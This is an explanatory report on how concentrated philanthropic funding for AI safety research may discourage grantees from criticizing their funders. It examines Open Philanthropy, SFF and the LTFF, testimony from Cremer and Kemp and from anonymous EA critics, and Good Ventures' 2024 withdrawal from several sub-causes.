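# Funder power and self-censorship among AI safety grantees

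## Who pays for AI safety work, and what would count as chilling dissent?

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. AI companies employ many of the people who do this work. Many others work at nonprofits, at universities or on their own, and depend on grants from a small number of donors. Some of these donors have ties to the companies that the work ought to scrutinize. People who need a donor's money may keep quiet about the donor's mistakes. This is usually called a chilling effect, in which people withhold lawful and sincere criticism because they expect someone to penalize them for it, whether or not anyone would.

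How reasonable that expectation is depends partly on how much of the money comes from one place, and on who decides about it.

### The funders and how they decide

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. The 2025 amounts in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the small grantmaking platform Manifund last updated on 1 November 2026, add up to about $566 million, and Coefficient accounts for $409 million of that, or roughly 72%. This share is approximate because many of the amounts are what Manifund calls best guesses, some money appears in two rows, and the total excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety staff.

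Most of Coefficient's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2026), wrote in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors. According to a description written before Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient, Good Ventures had no full-time staff, took no unsolicited requests and relied on the recommendations of Open Philanthropy and of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. A researcher whom Open Philanthropy had turned down therefore could not simply apply to Good Ventures instead.

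Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees through its own research, though it also runs open calls for proposals. A staff investigator studies each opportunity and, if it still looks promising, writes it up for senior staff and leadership to approve. Coefficient then recommends the grant to an outside funding partner for formal approval, and it reports that nearly every grant that reaches this stage is approved. Coefficient therefore effectively decides individual grants, although the donor can still rule out whole areas, as Good Ventures did in 2024.

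Under an older rule, Open Philanthropy wanted at least 90% of a program officer's grantmaking to go to grants that Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, then among its leaders, could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. Up to 10% could go to grants they did not believe in, subject to basic checks for risk to the organization. The rule allowed some disagreement, but it also gave every program officer a reason to consider what Tuna and Karnofsky would think.

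After a grant is paid, the investigator checks in from time to time, commonly every six months according to an older account by Open Philanthropy. Renewal requires another investigation much like the first. If Coefficient Giving decides not to renew a renewable grant, it often makes a final exit grant to soften the end of its support, usually for one more year at the same annual level. It does not guarantee exit grants, which it makes at its "sole discretion".

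The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) spreads the decision over more people. It distributed about $35 million in 2025, all on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. An applicant needs a Speculation Grant to be sure of consideration. This is a quick grant from one of about 40 people chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser. A group of Recommenders (twelve in 2026) then evaluates the applications. Each Recommender states how much good more money would do at each applicant, and an algorithm allocates funds on behalf of each Recommender in turn (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). In principle, a single enthusiastic Recommender can get money to an applicant the others dislike.

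However, donors always have the final say, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The organizers also influence the outcome. According to Manifund, Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that administers the process, said in September 2026 that some applications recommended by evaluators did not go forward. SFF also does not renew grants in the ordinary sense. Past grantees submit a new application for each round, usually to different Recommenders, and earlier support does not guarantee further funding.

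Individual researchers commonly applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Its parent organization, EA Funds, counts more than 820 LTFF grants after 2017, worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each on average. Its managers were part-time and spent most of their working hours doing the kind of work they funded, and anyone could apply at any time without an introduction. The fund closed in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), an outgoing manager explained that some of the most exciting grants, such as those to individuals or for work close to policy, had also created legal or reputational risks for the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. The manager had begun to decide what to consider with the host's constraints in mind. The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time head and open applications. It concentrates on early-stage work, with grants typically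 below $150,000, so projects that outgrow it will have to seek money from the larger funders.

AI companies also pay for outside safety work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the AI Safety Fund, a fund of over $10 million created in late 2023, alongside Tallinn and several philanthropies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Forum is the companies' joint industry body and now manages the fund. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may give much more. Manifund expects it to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the team in charge, and outsiders have no way to apply. Company employees are also becoming donors, and other funders are already planning how to spend what the outgoing LTFF manager described as billions of dollars from these employees.

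### Four explanations of silence

If a funder has two hundred grantees and hardly any of them ever criticizes it in public, that could have come about in quite different ways.

The most sinister form is retaliation, in which a funder reduces or refuses money because the grantee criticized it. An outsider sees only that a grantee spoke up and that its next application failed. But applications often fail, and a funder can nearly always point to a weakness in the project. To establish retaliation, an outsider would need to know the funder's internal reasons, or at least how similar grantees who kept quiet fared.

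A funder's decision can be hard to classify even when the funder states its reason openly. On 3 October 2026, SFF publicly withdrew its recommendation of a grant to John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, because of public statements of his that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF", as quoted by Manifund. SFF refused money over speech, but this was not retaliation in the sense above, since SFF did not give criticism of itself or its donors as the reason, though a nervous grantee may not make that distinction.

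Grantees can fear retaliation even if none has occurred. They censor themselves when they withhold something they believe to avoid the consequences of saying it. Some may also praise a strategy that they privately doubt. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view because of social or financial pressure. An outsider sees neither critics nor punishments, and any evidence would be in what the same people say differently in private.

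Selection can also keep dissent from the public without anyone being silenced, because the funder chooses people who already agree with it. The dissenters are among the rejected applicants and the people who never applied. Coefficient seeks out most of its grantees itself, so many of the people it passes over will never have received a rejection letter. Selection need not be improper. A funder that considers a line of research promising will naturally fund people who agree, and it would be odd to demand that it spend half its budget on work it considers useless.

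Finally, the grantees may have thought about the issue and concluded that the funder is right. This honest agreement is hard to distinguish from selection because in both cases grantees mean what they say and would say the same in a private interview. If qualified people without grants disagree with the funder much more often than grantees do, selection is the better explanation, or part of it, though money may also have changed some grantees' minds.

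The explanations also interact. One real act of retaliation, or one believable rumour of it, can frighten many people into silence, leaving the funder no critics to punish. A tolerant funder and a thoroughly frightened field would therefore both produce few known cases of retaliation. Grantees can also misread the silence. If most of them have private doubts and each takes the others' silence for agreement, the result is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold a view and wrongly believe that most others do not.

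### What speaking costs

A little arithmetic makes the part played by fear more precise. Let *V* be the value that a grantee places on making a criticism public, in dollars. Let *p* be the chance, as the grantee sees it, that speaking will cost the funding, and *L* the loss if that happens. A grantee who weighs only these things speaks if

*V* > *p* × *L*.

A small organization with a $200,000 grant and no other income has *L* = $200,000. If its director puts *p* at 2%, the expected cost of speaking is $4,000. At 20%, it is $40,000. A director who values the criticism at $10,000 will publish it at 2% but not at 20%.

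That calculation depends on what the director believes the funder would do, not on what it would actually do. The true chance could be zero and the director at 20% would still say nothing, so a field can be chilled even when its funder has no intention of punishing anyone. The belief is also slow to correct, because people naturally learn how a funder treats critics by watching what happens to some of them, and when everyone keeps quiet there are no cases to watch.

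If the same organization instead has three funders who each pay a third of the $200,000 and decide independently, the potential loss depends on how many of them the criticism might anger. If it might anger only one, $66,667 is at stake. If it might anger each of the three with probability *p*, the average loss is the same as with a sole funder, but the chance of losing all the money falls from *p* to *p*³.

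| | *p* = 2% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Sole funder: expected loss | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| Sole funder: chance of losing everything | 2% | 20% |
| Three funders, one might retaliate: expected loss | $1,333 | $13,333 |
| Three funders, all might retaliate: expected loss | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| Three funders, all might retaliate: chance of losing everything | 0.0008% | 0.8% |

For an organization that could survive losing some of its funding but not all of it, the rows on losing everything probably matter most. But having more funders also raises the chance of losing at least one. If each of three funders has a 20% chance of taking offence and withdrawing, the chance that at least one withdraws is about 49%, compared with 20% for a single funder. A grantee who dreads a quarrel with any funder could therefore feel more inhibited with three funders than with one.

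Funders in AI safety are often only partly independent of one another. Moskovitz, whose foundation is Coefficient's main source of money, joined SFF as a second donor in 2026 and pays $29.03 million of its main round, compared with Tallinn's $34.10 million. Both men also back Lightcone Commons, a new grant process that uses a version of SFF's method. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists the research nonprofit's five principal supporters for 2025: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund. The list is diverse by the field's standards, but Tallinn is behind SFF, and both he and Schmidt Sciences supported the AI Safety Fund. Funders that share a donor may still decide differently, since different people read the applications, but a grantee who has offended that donor cannot count them as separate chances.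 If all three funders in the example would follow one another's lead, the organization in effect has a sole funder.

*L* is what the grantee would lose after taking alternatives into account, so a year's exit grant or a job offer elsewhere lowers it. *L* can also exceed the grant, because the reputational economy (the informal exchange of references, opinions and introductions that affects who gets grants, jobs and invitations) may spread one funder's displeasure to people who have never met the critic. *V* is only what the criticism is worth to the critic. If a funder is making a serious mistake, the benefit of pointing it out goes mostly to the rest of the field, while the critic alone risks the loss. Even a fairly small *p* may then suppress criticism that would have been worth having.

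### Criticism of whom?

The chance of a penalty, real or imagined, also depends on what the grantee criticizes. A grantee may want to criticize the funder itself for slow or opaque decisions, a conflict of interest, or a program officer's conduct. This is the most personal kind of criticism, because the people who read it may also handle the grant's renewal.

Dissent can also target a funder's strategic bets, meaning its judgement about which research, policies or organizations deserve money. Funders sometimes criticize these bets themselves. Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025), its chief executive, called this rate of spending too slow in retrospect. A grantee who had complained of slow spending a year earlier would have made a criticism that he later shared. This is some evidence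 that Open Philanthropy is open to argument about strategy, though it does not show how the complaint would have been received at the time.

The remaining target of criticism is an AI company to which the funder has ties, such as investments, friends or former colleagues. The funder may not object to the criticism, but the grantee has to guess whether it would side with the company. That guess will differ by funder. Tallinn's published priorities for SFF include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, so harsh criticism of AI companies is hardly dissent there, while arguing that such restrictions are a mistake would be. A grantee who feels free to attack OpenAI may therefore still hesitate to question their own funder's strategy, so questions about whether grantees feel able to speak freely should specify whom they would be criticizing.

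## What have grantees and researchers said about holding back criticism?

The best-known testimony comes from researchers who study existential risks, threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Advanced AI is one of these threats, and research on them relied on many of the same donors as AI safety. Many researchers in both fields also belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited money and time. They posted many of their complaints about funders on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, often anonymously.

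### Warnings from senior colleagues

In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper criticizing what they called the techno-utopian approach to existential risk, which they considered by far the most influential in the field. Cremer's forum post announcing it, *Democratising Risk* (2021), dealt mostly with how hard the paper had been to publish. It had reached its 28th version. More than 20 people had reviewed it, and Cremer and Kemp had sought out about half of them as likely sceptics.

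Cremer said that many reviewers disagreed respectfully and improved the argument, but that others tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending important funders. These reviewers, often senior scholars, told her and Kemp privately that criticizing central EA figures could make it impossible to get money from EA sources such as Open Philanthropy. She said she and Kemp did not know whether these concerns were warranted.

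Cremer and Kemp had both worked in places where people would take such a warning seriously. Cremer had been a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to *The good delusion* (2022), a magazine article about the movement, and Kemp worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Cremer wrote that the two had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors in disagreements over the paper, including disagreements about whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. The harm they suffered came from colleagues, and people only predicted that they would lose funding.

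Cremer heard the warnings herself, but she could report only the scholars' fear, and they were guessing at what Open Philanthropy would do. When a commenter asked whether the threat was real, she replied that she and Kemp had pressed the scholars for evidence and found their reasons unconvincing. Her own experience with people at Open Philanthropy suggested the opposite. She thought the funder might be behaving perfectly well while researchers who influenced their junior colleagues' funding and jobs acted as if it would behave badly.

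A senior scholar may also weigh the risk differently from the author. Suppose the head of an institute with $2 million in EA grants thinks a junior colleague's paper has a 2% chance of costing the institute all of that money. The expected loss is $40,000, and the head gets little of the credit for the paper. If the author has a $50,000 grant and sees the same 2% chance of losing it, the author's expected loss is $1,000. They can agree about how tolerant the funder is and still disagree about whether to publish, and the head has more authority.

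Reviewers may have had other reasons to object. A commenter called Rubi thought that most of the hostility arose because the paper covered too much and asserted more than it argued. The authors answered that they had meant to list open questions, which required breadth. Cremer suspected that some accusations of poor scholarship had more to do with friendship and loyalty to EA. Émile Torres, a harsh public critic of the movement, had also worked on an early draft, and one commenter thought this might explain the reception. Cremer replied that the people whose reactions she described had not known about that draft.

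Cremer also wrote that many EAs had privately thanked the authors for a paper they would not have dared to write themselves. She said some had reached the same conclusions independently and asked not to be named. This is self-censorship, but Cremer is the only source for it, and these people may have worried as much about friends and employers as about funders.

### What the funders answered

Several grantmakers replied under the post. William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of EA's founders, said he was sorry that the authors had to worry about funding. He offered to fund or otherwise support in-depth criticism of EA, of longtermism (the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority) or of the practical conclusions people had drawn from them. He gave an email address for suggestions and promised to try to consider them or pass them on by the end of January.

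Another grantmaker wrote that the criticisms would not count against the authors or their institutions in any decision he made. A commenter, apparently from Open Philanthropy, added that whoever had predicted that the funders would be displeased did not speak for that organization, and hoped someone could tell them so. The head of EA Funds was also interested in funding critiques.

These replies are first-hand evidence of what the funders intended, or at least what they were willing to promise in public. MacAskill went further than the others by offering money, which could pay for a critique that nobody would otherwise have time to write. But he could not protect a researcher whose main grant came from someone else.

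One commenter who recommended grants said that criticism of orthodoxy would be a strong point in an applicant's favour if it was well argued. That condition is reasonable, but the funder decides what counts as well argued. Rubi thought it legitimate to refuse money over poor criticism, but a sign of terrible epistemics (habits of reasoning) to refuse it over disagreement with the dominant view. Rubi acknowledged that this is difficult because funders have to tell the two apart while holding the dominant view themselves.

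An anonymous participant in the same discussion described their own fear that vocal disagreement "would probably destroy any prospects of getting hired or funded" by EA organizations.

At first, Cremer fared better than the warnings had suggested. She wrote later in the discussion that EAs had so far been kind to her since publication and seemed more aware of the risk of self-censorship. This is weak evidence about funding, though, because any effect on grants could take much longer to appear.

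Just over a year later, Cremer was plainly not censoring herself, whatever harm the earlier dispute had done her. In *How effective altruists ignored risk*, an essay for Vox, Cremer (2023) criticized the movement to a general audience after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of EA's largest donors. A reader called JWS, commenting when Griffes (2023) shared the essay as *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk*, said Cremer did not think longtermism or utilitarianism was the main cause of Bankman-Fried's conduct. JWS thought she had raised some legitimate concerns and taken a few potshots, and hoped she would not give up on the community.

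### Critics without names

Two weeks before the Vox essay, a group of about ten EAs posted *Doing EA Better* (2023), a critique of more than 20,000 words. Most of them worked on existential risk, and most said they either held precarious jobs that depended on grants or were living on savings while they applied for funding. They had written most of the post before FTX collapsed, so their fear must have begun before it.

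The authors stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers, their access to EA spaces and their chances of ever getting funded again. In their experience, funding mattered most, especially for anyone who questioned the movement's basic assumptions or its prominent figures. Prominent funders had said that applicants should feel free to share critical views. The authors were sure that the funders meant it, but still found it hard to trust that the promise would hold.

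One reason was that the authors had repeatedly seen grantmakers publicly dismiss scientific work because the people doing it were not "value-aligned" enough, which they took to mean agreeing with a particular package of EA beliefs. If their account is accurate, they observed this selection directly. Their other reasons were less direct. They saw few dissenting projects get funded, noticed that grantmakers had similar backgrounds and opinions, and thought it likely that word of a heretical application would spread among funders who knew one another.

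If few dissenters get funding, applicants can't easily tell whether the cause is retaliation, selection or a lack of good dissenting proposals. An Open Philanthropy staff member has written that most guesses about why it did not fund something are wrong.

The authors also cited the dispute over Cremer and Kemp's paper, which they said had caused significant conflict within the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk for much of 2021. They may have known about this independently, but treating their post and Cremer's as entirely separate testimony would still partly count the same episode twice.

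Another of their examples was an essay warning against taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. It was entered in a contest that rewarded criticism of EA, but its author still used a pseudonym for fear of damaging their career. The essay won nothing, though the judges may have passed over it for reasons unrelated to its warning. Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed soon afterwards.

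The authors later wrote that several commenters said they had kept quiet on particular issues because they feared losing access to EA funding and spaces. These commenters would be better witnesses to self-censorship than the authors, who did publish. But the authors' account of their testimony is second-hand and lacks detail about what the commenters withheld.

A former researcher at an EA organization objected that the argument was somewhat self-fulfilling, because the authors had chosen a pseudonym and then used it as evidence that critics need pseudonyms. The commenter had also seen no evidence that Cremer and Kemp got the reception they described. The authors had already argued that a chilling effect stops people from publishing critiques, which would leave few examples to point to, but there would also be few if hardly anyone had held anything back.

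People may use pseudonyms for reasons other than funding. One person who had criticized sexual relationships within the EA community under a pseudonym said that funding did not explain the decision and that decentralizing EA would not have led them to use their real name.

Holden Karnofsky, replying for Open Philanthropy, sympathized with people who depended on a single funder and felt they had to be careful. But he thought Open Philanthropy was much more likely to reject people for a lack of output, or of proposals that fit its goals, than for opinions it disagreed with. This would reassure someone whose disagreement had nothing to do with the proposed work, but not someone who thought Open Philanthropy had the wrong goals and wanted to do research on that basis.

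The people posting as ConcernedEAs were not persuaded by such assurances. They said they would probably remain anonymous until they saw "costly signals" that public criticism would not damage a person's career, funding or social prospects. A costly signal is an action that someone insincere would be unwilling to take, such as funding an organization that has just embarrassed the funder in public. A promise of tolerance doesn't qualify, because an insincere funder could easily make one.

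Other anonymous critics wrote about the organizations that received the money. In 2023, a group called Omega published *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs*, a series on organizations with more than $10 million a year in funding. Omega spent at least 50 hours on its post about Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had supported. The post criticized Redwood's lack of senior machine-learning staff, among other things, and reported that around ten people had left, about the same as the number of researchers who remained. On the forum LessWrong, Anonymous Omega attributed part of its scepticism about Conjecture, an AI safety company, to the limited research record of the company's staff and leaders.

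The pseudonym alone does not show whom the authors feared. Arguing that Redwood is weak implies that its funders chose badly, which could make critics wary of those funders. But people who criticize a leading organization in a small field may also have friends on its staff or later want a job there, and either would be a reason to be discreet even if its funder welcomed the criticism.

Anonymity also makes such criticism harder to judge. One forum user demanded that Omega disclose its authors' funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest, citing the right to face one's accuser. Readers could reasonably wonder whether a competitor for the same grants had written the critiques. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, strongly disagreed with the posts on Redwood and Conjecture but offered to give feedback on future ones.

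Habryka has criticized funders under his own name, although Lightcone, which he heads, had received money through Open Philanthropy. TimothyTelleenLawton (2025), in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, introduced a podcast in which Habryka claimed that Dustin Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. He said this severely limited what Open Philanthropy could fund, because a project now had to pose an obviously low reputational risk. Habryka could see some effects of a change in funding as the head of a grantee, but he was reporting or inferring Moskovitz's motives. His claim is about reputation in general, so grantees who believe it may avoid any controversial statement, not only criticism of the funder.

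In 2026, the outgoing LTFF manager admitted to anticipating the host's constraints. This is closer to a first-hand account of self-restraint, but the manager held back grants rather than opinions.

### How much weight the testimony can bear

The accounts differ in how much the speakers saw for themselves.

| Testimony | Speaker's funding | What they feared, and from whom | Basis | Threat from a funder |
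|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cremer and Kemp, 2021 | Researchers at institutes with an interest in EA funding | Loss of funding for themselves and their institutes, from EA funders | Heard the warnings first-hand; funders' attitude second-hand | None described |
| *Doing EA Better*, 2023 | Mostly grantees or applicants, by their own account | Loss of grants, careers and access, from funders and their circle | Own fear first-hand; likely penalty mostly inferred | None described in its argument about funding |
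| Omega, 2023 | Unclear | Unclear | Its own assessment of the organizations | Unclear |
| Habryka, 2025 | Head of an organization that had received Open Philanthropy money | Limits on grants for reputational reasons, from Good Ventures | Partly observed, partly inferred | Claims a restriction on funding, not a threat |

The testimony is good evidence that some people were afraid. *Doing EA Better* reports that fear first-hand, and it was published anonymously even though that meant giving up any credit for a long piece of unpaid work. It may exaggerate the fear to strengthen its case for reform. But Cremer described similar fears among senior scholars more than a year earlier, though she doubted that Open Philanthropy deserved them.

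These accounts don't show how common the fear was. Ten frightened authors could be nearly all the frightened people in the field or a small fraction of them. People with a grievance are more likely to write about funders, which makes the fear look more widespread than it is. But the most frightened people may not post even under a pseudonym, which makes it look less widespread. Nobody can correct for either bias without knowing how many grantees had a criticism to make.

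Funders have similar difficulty judging the problem from their own experience. A commenter in another forum discussion pointed out that people who mostly agree with a funder may feel safe enough to push back on details, while those with more important disagreements say nothing. The funder then hears plenty of criticism and concludes that everyone feels free to speak.

The testimony is even weaker evidence on whether the fear was well founded. Judging that would require knowing how funders treated people who did speak, and a handful of cases would not be enough. If ten grantees openly criticized a funder and each independently had a 5% chance of losing money for it, there would be about a 60% chance that none of them lost any. If the risk were 20% each, that chance would still be about 11%. Ten unharmed critics would therefore be some evidence against a 20% risk but little evidence against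 a 5% risk, which may be enough to keep a small organization quiet.

The senior scholars who warned Cremer and Kemp could best explain whether their fear had any basis in a funder's conduct. A funder may once have hinted to them that criticism would be unwelcome, or they may only have heard rumours from other worried scholars. Cremer withheld their names to protect their privacy, so outsiders cannot ask them.

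## What did Good Ventures stop funding in 2024, and what followed?

In June 2024 Good Ventures, the field's largest donor, announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", meaning narrower topics within the areas it supported. By default, it would also take on no new causes in the near term. The sub-causes it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It expected to keep increasing its giving in its existing areas.

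### The announcement

Good Ventures said it had expanded quickly over the previous couple of years and stretched itself too thin. Each new topic took up its leaders' time and energy, and it wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies, where they felt "more bought in". It apologized to the grantees, said it had already notified those immediately affected, and said the decision did not reflect the value of their work. It acknowledged that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good, and hoped other donors would fund some of them.

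The foundation said that it had made this decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff. Berger, who shared the news on the EA Forum, apologized to grantees for the "negative surprise" and for Open Philanthropy's part in failing to anticipate it. He called heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially in work on global catastrophic risks, which includes AI safety. He argued that more donors would make these fields more stable, partly because Good Ventures would no longer have to spend so much time and energy dealing with being far larger than other donors.

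Berger warned that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for grants that drew on Good Ventures' limited attention. When a commenter asked whether Open Philanthropy could still do what it thought most effective, he said that Good Ventures had not deferred to it on the pros and cons of this decision. Habryka was confident that a staff survey would show a huge shift, with staff no longer able to make a non-trivial part of their most valuable grants. Berger apparently replied that "non-trivial" was right and "huge" was a judgement call. A grantee working on one of the abandoned topics could therefore fully convince a program officer and still not receive funding.

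The 5% figure measures the exits as a share of Good Ventures' giving. Suppose, for illustration, that Good Ventures had been giving $500 million a year. The exits could then have come to as much as $25 million, and a grantee that received $2 million a year would have accounted for 0.4% of the total. Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit that studies wild animal welfare and funds other scientists to do so, was receiving about $2 million a year, roughly half of its budget.

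### Which topics were they?

A few months later, in an EA Forum post titled *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, someone asked what the exits had cost particular groups and noted that neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy had published a list of the affected topics or organizations. Berger had given only one example, research on whether digital minds could matter morally, which he described as a possible new focus area that his staff had wanted to explore and Good Ventures did not plan to fund. So Good Ventures was, at least in part, declining to enter this field rather than leaving it. A commenter found it strange that Berger had named nothing else, since donors who might have filled the other gaps couldn't tell what they were.

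Affected organizations identified some of the unnamed areas. Wild Animal Initiative reported that Good Ventures was requiring Open Philanthropy to stop funding work on wild animals. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, reported the same about wild animals and farmed invertebrates such as shrimp and insects. Another commenter listed these areas along with digital minds and gene editing, but did not say how they knew.

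Habryka said that Good Ventures had also stopped funding the rationality community, a movement centred on LessWrong that overlaps with EA and tries to improve how people reason. He based this on an email he had received as head of Lightcone and on what he had heard secondhand. He was also the main source for the claim about right-of-center AI policy, which he attributed to conversations with people at or close to Open Philanthropy.

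| Topic | Who reported it | How they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Berger | Official, as a new area that Good Ventures would not fund |
| Wild animal welfare | Wild Animal Initiative, Rethink Priorities | First-hand, as grantees |
| Farmed invertebrates | Rethink Priorities | First-hand, as a grantee |
| Gene editing | A commenter | Unstated |
| Rationality community building | Habryka | First-hand from an email, otherwise hearsay; Moskovitz's comments support it |
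| Right-of-center AI policy | Habryka | Second-hand; Open Philanthropy later confirmed it in part |

Partial confirmation came in October 2025, when Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures would now consider "a wider range" of right-of-center AI policy work. This implies that the range had been narrower before, but it does not show that Good Ventures had ruled out all such work.

### The dispute over motive

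Some readers doubted that a shortage of time was the real reason. One asked why digital minds should take up more of the donor's attention than technical AI safety research, and suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism for not being convinced. Habryka agreed. He also guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna had strong opinions about anything that might harm their public reputation, or that was "weird" in a way that might cause them other problems.

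Moskovitz replied at length. He has since deleted his forum account, as TimothyTelleenLawton noted, so his comments now appear as anonymous, as do some by other people. An earlier copy of his profile lists several of his comments under his name. Others can be attributed to him because people in the discussion quoted him by name or addressed him as the donor.

Moskovitz first told Habryka that he generally believed all the topics were valuable in expectation, but that the guess about reputation and weirdness was "basically right". He added that the downsides affected the EA movement as well as him and Tuna. Work on digital minds, for example, could make people think AI safety was mostly about machines becoming conscious. Readers took this as an admission that he was protecting his reputation, and he withdrew it, saying that everyone seemed to have misunderstood what he was affirming. He had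 read Habryka's remark about weirdness as covering far more than publicity. He wrote that "PR risk" was an unnecessarily narrow way to think about it, because energy, attention, stress and political influence were all more limited than money. Habryka then said that he had not meant only publicity either.

Moskovitz gave two examples of burdens unrelated to the size of a grant. His national political work made him anxious about retribution, but he believed in the work and put up with the anxiety. Insect welfare was cheap, but after long thought he was still not convinced that insects deserved attention ahead of chickens, cows or pigs. He preferred to let someone who felt strongly about the cause take over.

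Moskovitz also felt responsible for whatever his money made possible, even when he gave through intermediaries. He wrote that he no longer wanted to wake up and discover that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed. In San Francisco, he said, people reviled him and Tuna for supporting the district attorney Chesa Boudin. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, and his and Tuna's only connection to him was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later backed him.

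This helps to explain why he dropped whole topics rather than individual grantees. He said he had first tried to make narrow cuts, but could not predict from his first impression of a grant how it would turn out. He also did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough. He settled for what he called broad strokes, knowing that they would forgo some potential value.

One commenter observed that most of the past year's bad press about EA had concerned work that Good Ventures was still funding. This suggests that publicity wasn't the whole explanation, though a donor might also drop a topic before journalists find it. Moskovitz answered that he came from the "less is less" school of PR, so he evidently did care about publicity. He knows his own motives best, though he had some interest in making them sound respectable. But he also admitted to stress, fear of political retribution and doubts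 about his own grantmaker, which don't flatter him. Reputation was probably one of several burdens he had grown tired of.

Moskovitz did not list criticism by grantees among his reasons for leaving a topic, but he did object to how members of the rationality community handled speech. He thought rationalists made room for fringe opinions through "decoupling", the habit of judging a claim separately from its associations or from whoever makes it. He wrote that he could not control which norms EA chose, but he could control whether he fuelled them. Habryka called the policy a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions. He thought people working on AI risk had to be free to follow arguments to unpopular places, and that donors should judge them on their consistency and the accuracy of their predictions. Moskovitz thought the community should find funders who believed in its norms.

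On the available evidence, the exits therefore don't fit the definition of retaliation, but they show that Good Ventures was willing to withdraw from a community partly because of the views that community tolerated.

### The chilling effect that Moskovitz accepted

Moskovitz's acknowledgement of a chilling effect came out of a joke. A commenter had said that only Habryka seemed frustrated with Moskovitz, and Moskovitz confirmed that Habryka disliked "us especially". Habryka replied that he respected a huge number of people at Open Philanthropy but also had hard feelings. He thought an organization could get many things right and still do a great deal of harm.

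Moskovitz then asked Habryka to distinguish Open Philanthropy from its staff. As far as Moskovitz knew, it had not fired anyone over this, and many of its staff agreed with Habryka or wanted to keep working with him. Moskovitz did not work from the office, so he trusted Habryka's reading of their feelings more than his own. On that basis, he wrote, "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he had not been aiming for this and would try to mitigate it if he could.

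The sentence most naturally refers to the staff, and "empirically" is a strong word for an impression of their state of mind that he got second-hand from Habryka. Neither man said what the staff were holding back. They might have avoided Habryka, stopped suggesting certain grants or kept their disagreements with the donor to themselves, and only the last of these is clearly self-censorship.

Even so, he had little to gain by conceding the point. The concession also matters to grantees, although it was not about them. A program officer who hesitates to defend an unpopular project to the donor is little help to the people running it. If they sense that hesitation, they have reason to be careful, whatever Moskovitz intends.

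Habryka thanked him and said he might occasionally write about chilling effects he noticed, and perhaps suggest ways to reduce them. The two did not agree on any specific measure. Elsewhere in the discussion, Moskovitz said he would be happy to leave Open Philanthropy's board, or to enlarge it so that his vote counted for less. But he thought his power came from the absence of other donors, not from his formal position.

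### What happened to the grantees

Open Philanthropy had committed $6 million to Wild Animal Initiative for July 2023 to June 2026, and confirmed that it would pay the rest of that grant. After that, it would give the organization nothing more, and it would fund no new projects in the field. This gave Wild Animal Initiative about two years to prepare. Several sources assured the organization that Open Philanthropy still thought the organization's work was effective.

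The news came after the organization's income from other donors had fallen from $1.7 million in 2022 to $1.3 million in 2023. It considered layoffs and cuts to its funding for outside scientists, which had been $1 million to $2 million a year. It thought about $300,000 a year, spread over three to ten projects, would be just enough for researchers to keep seeing it as a source of support. It also set out to raise $240,000 by the end of 2024 from people giving $10,000 or less, because it did not want to depend on a single funder again.

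Within months, a replacement funder, the Navigation Fund, made a non-binding commitment to sustain support for recurring grantees through 2026, according to *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*. That was six months past the end of Open Philanthropy's grant to Wild Animal Initiative. The organization had already warned that even a full replacement would not restore its former financial security, because it could not know whether a new funder would stay. It set a budget goal of about $3.78 million for 2025 and a 2024 fundraising target of $2.68 million, and warned that it might have to cut programs without much more money.

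Rethink Priorities was in a similar position. One of its representatives, answering *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, wrote that much of its work over the previous 18 months, including its publications on shrimp and farmed insects, had been funded under the animal topics that Good Ventures dropped. The Navigation Fund had agreed to sustain Rethink Priorities' insect work through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. The representative also believed that the organization had lost significant funding for digital sentience research, but called this estimate speculative. Rethink Priorities had raised some replacement funds for that research, but had no long-term commitment.

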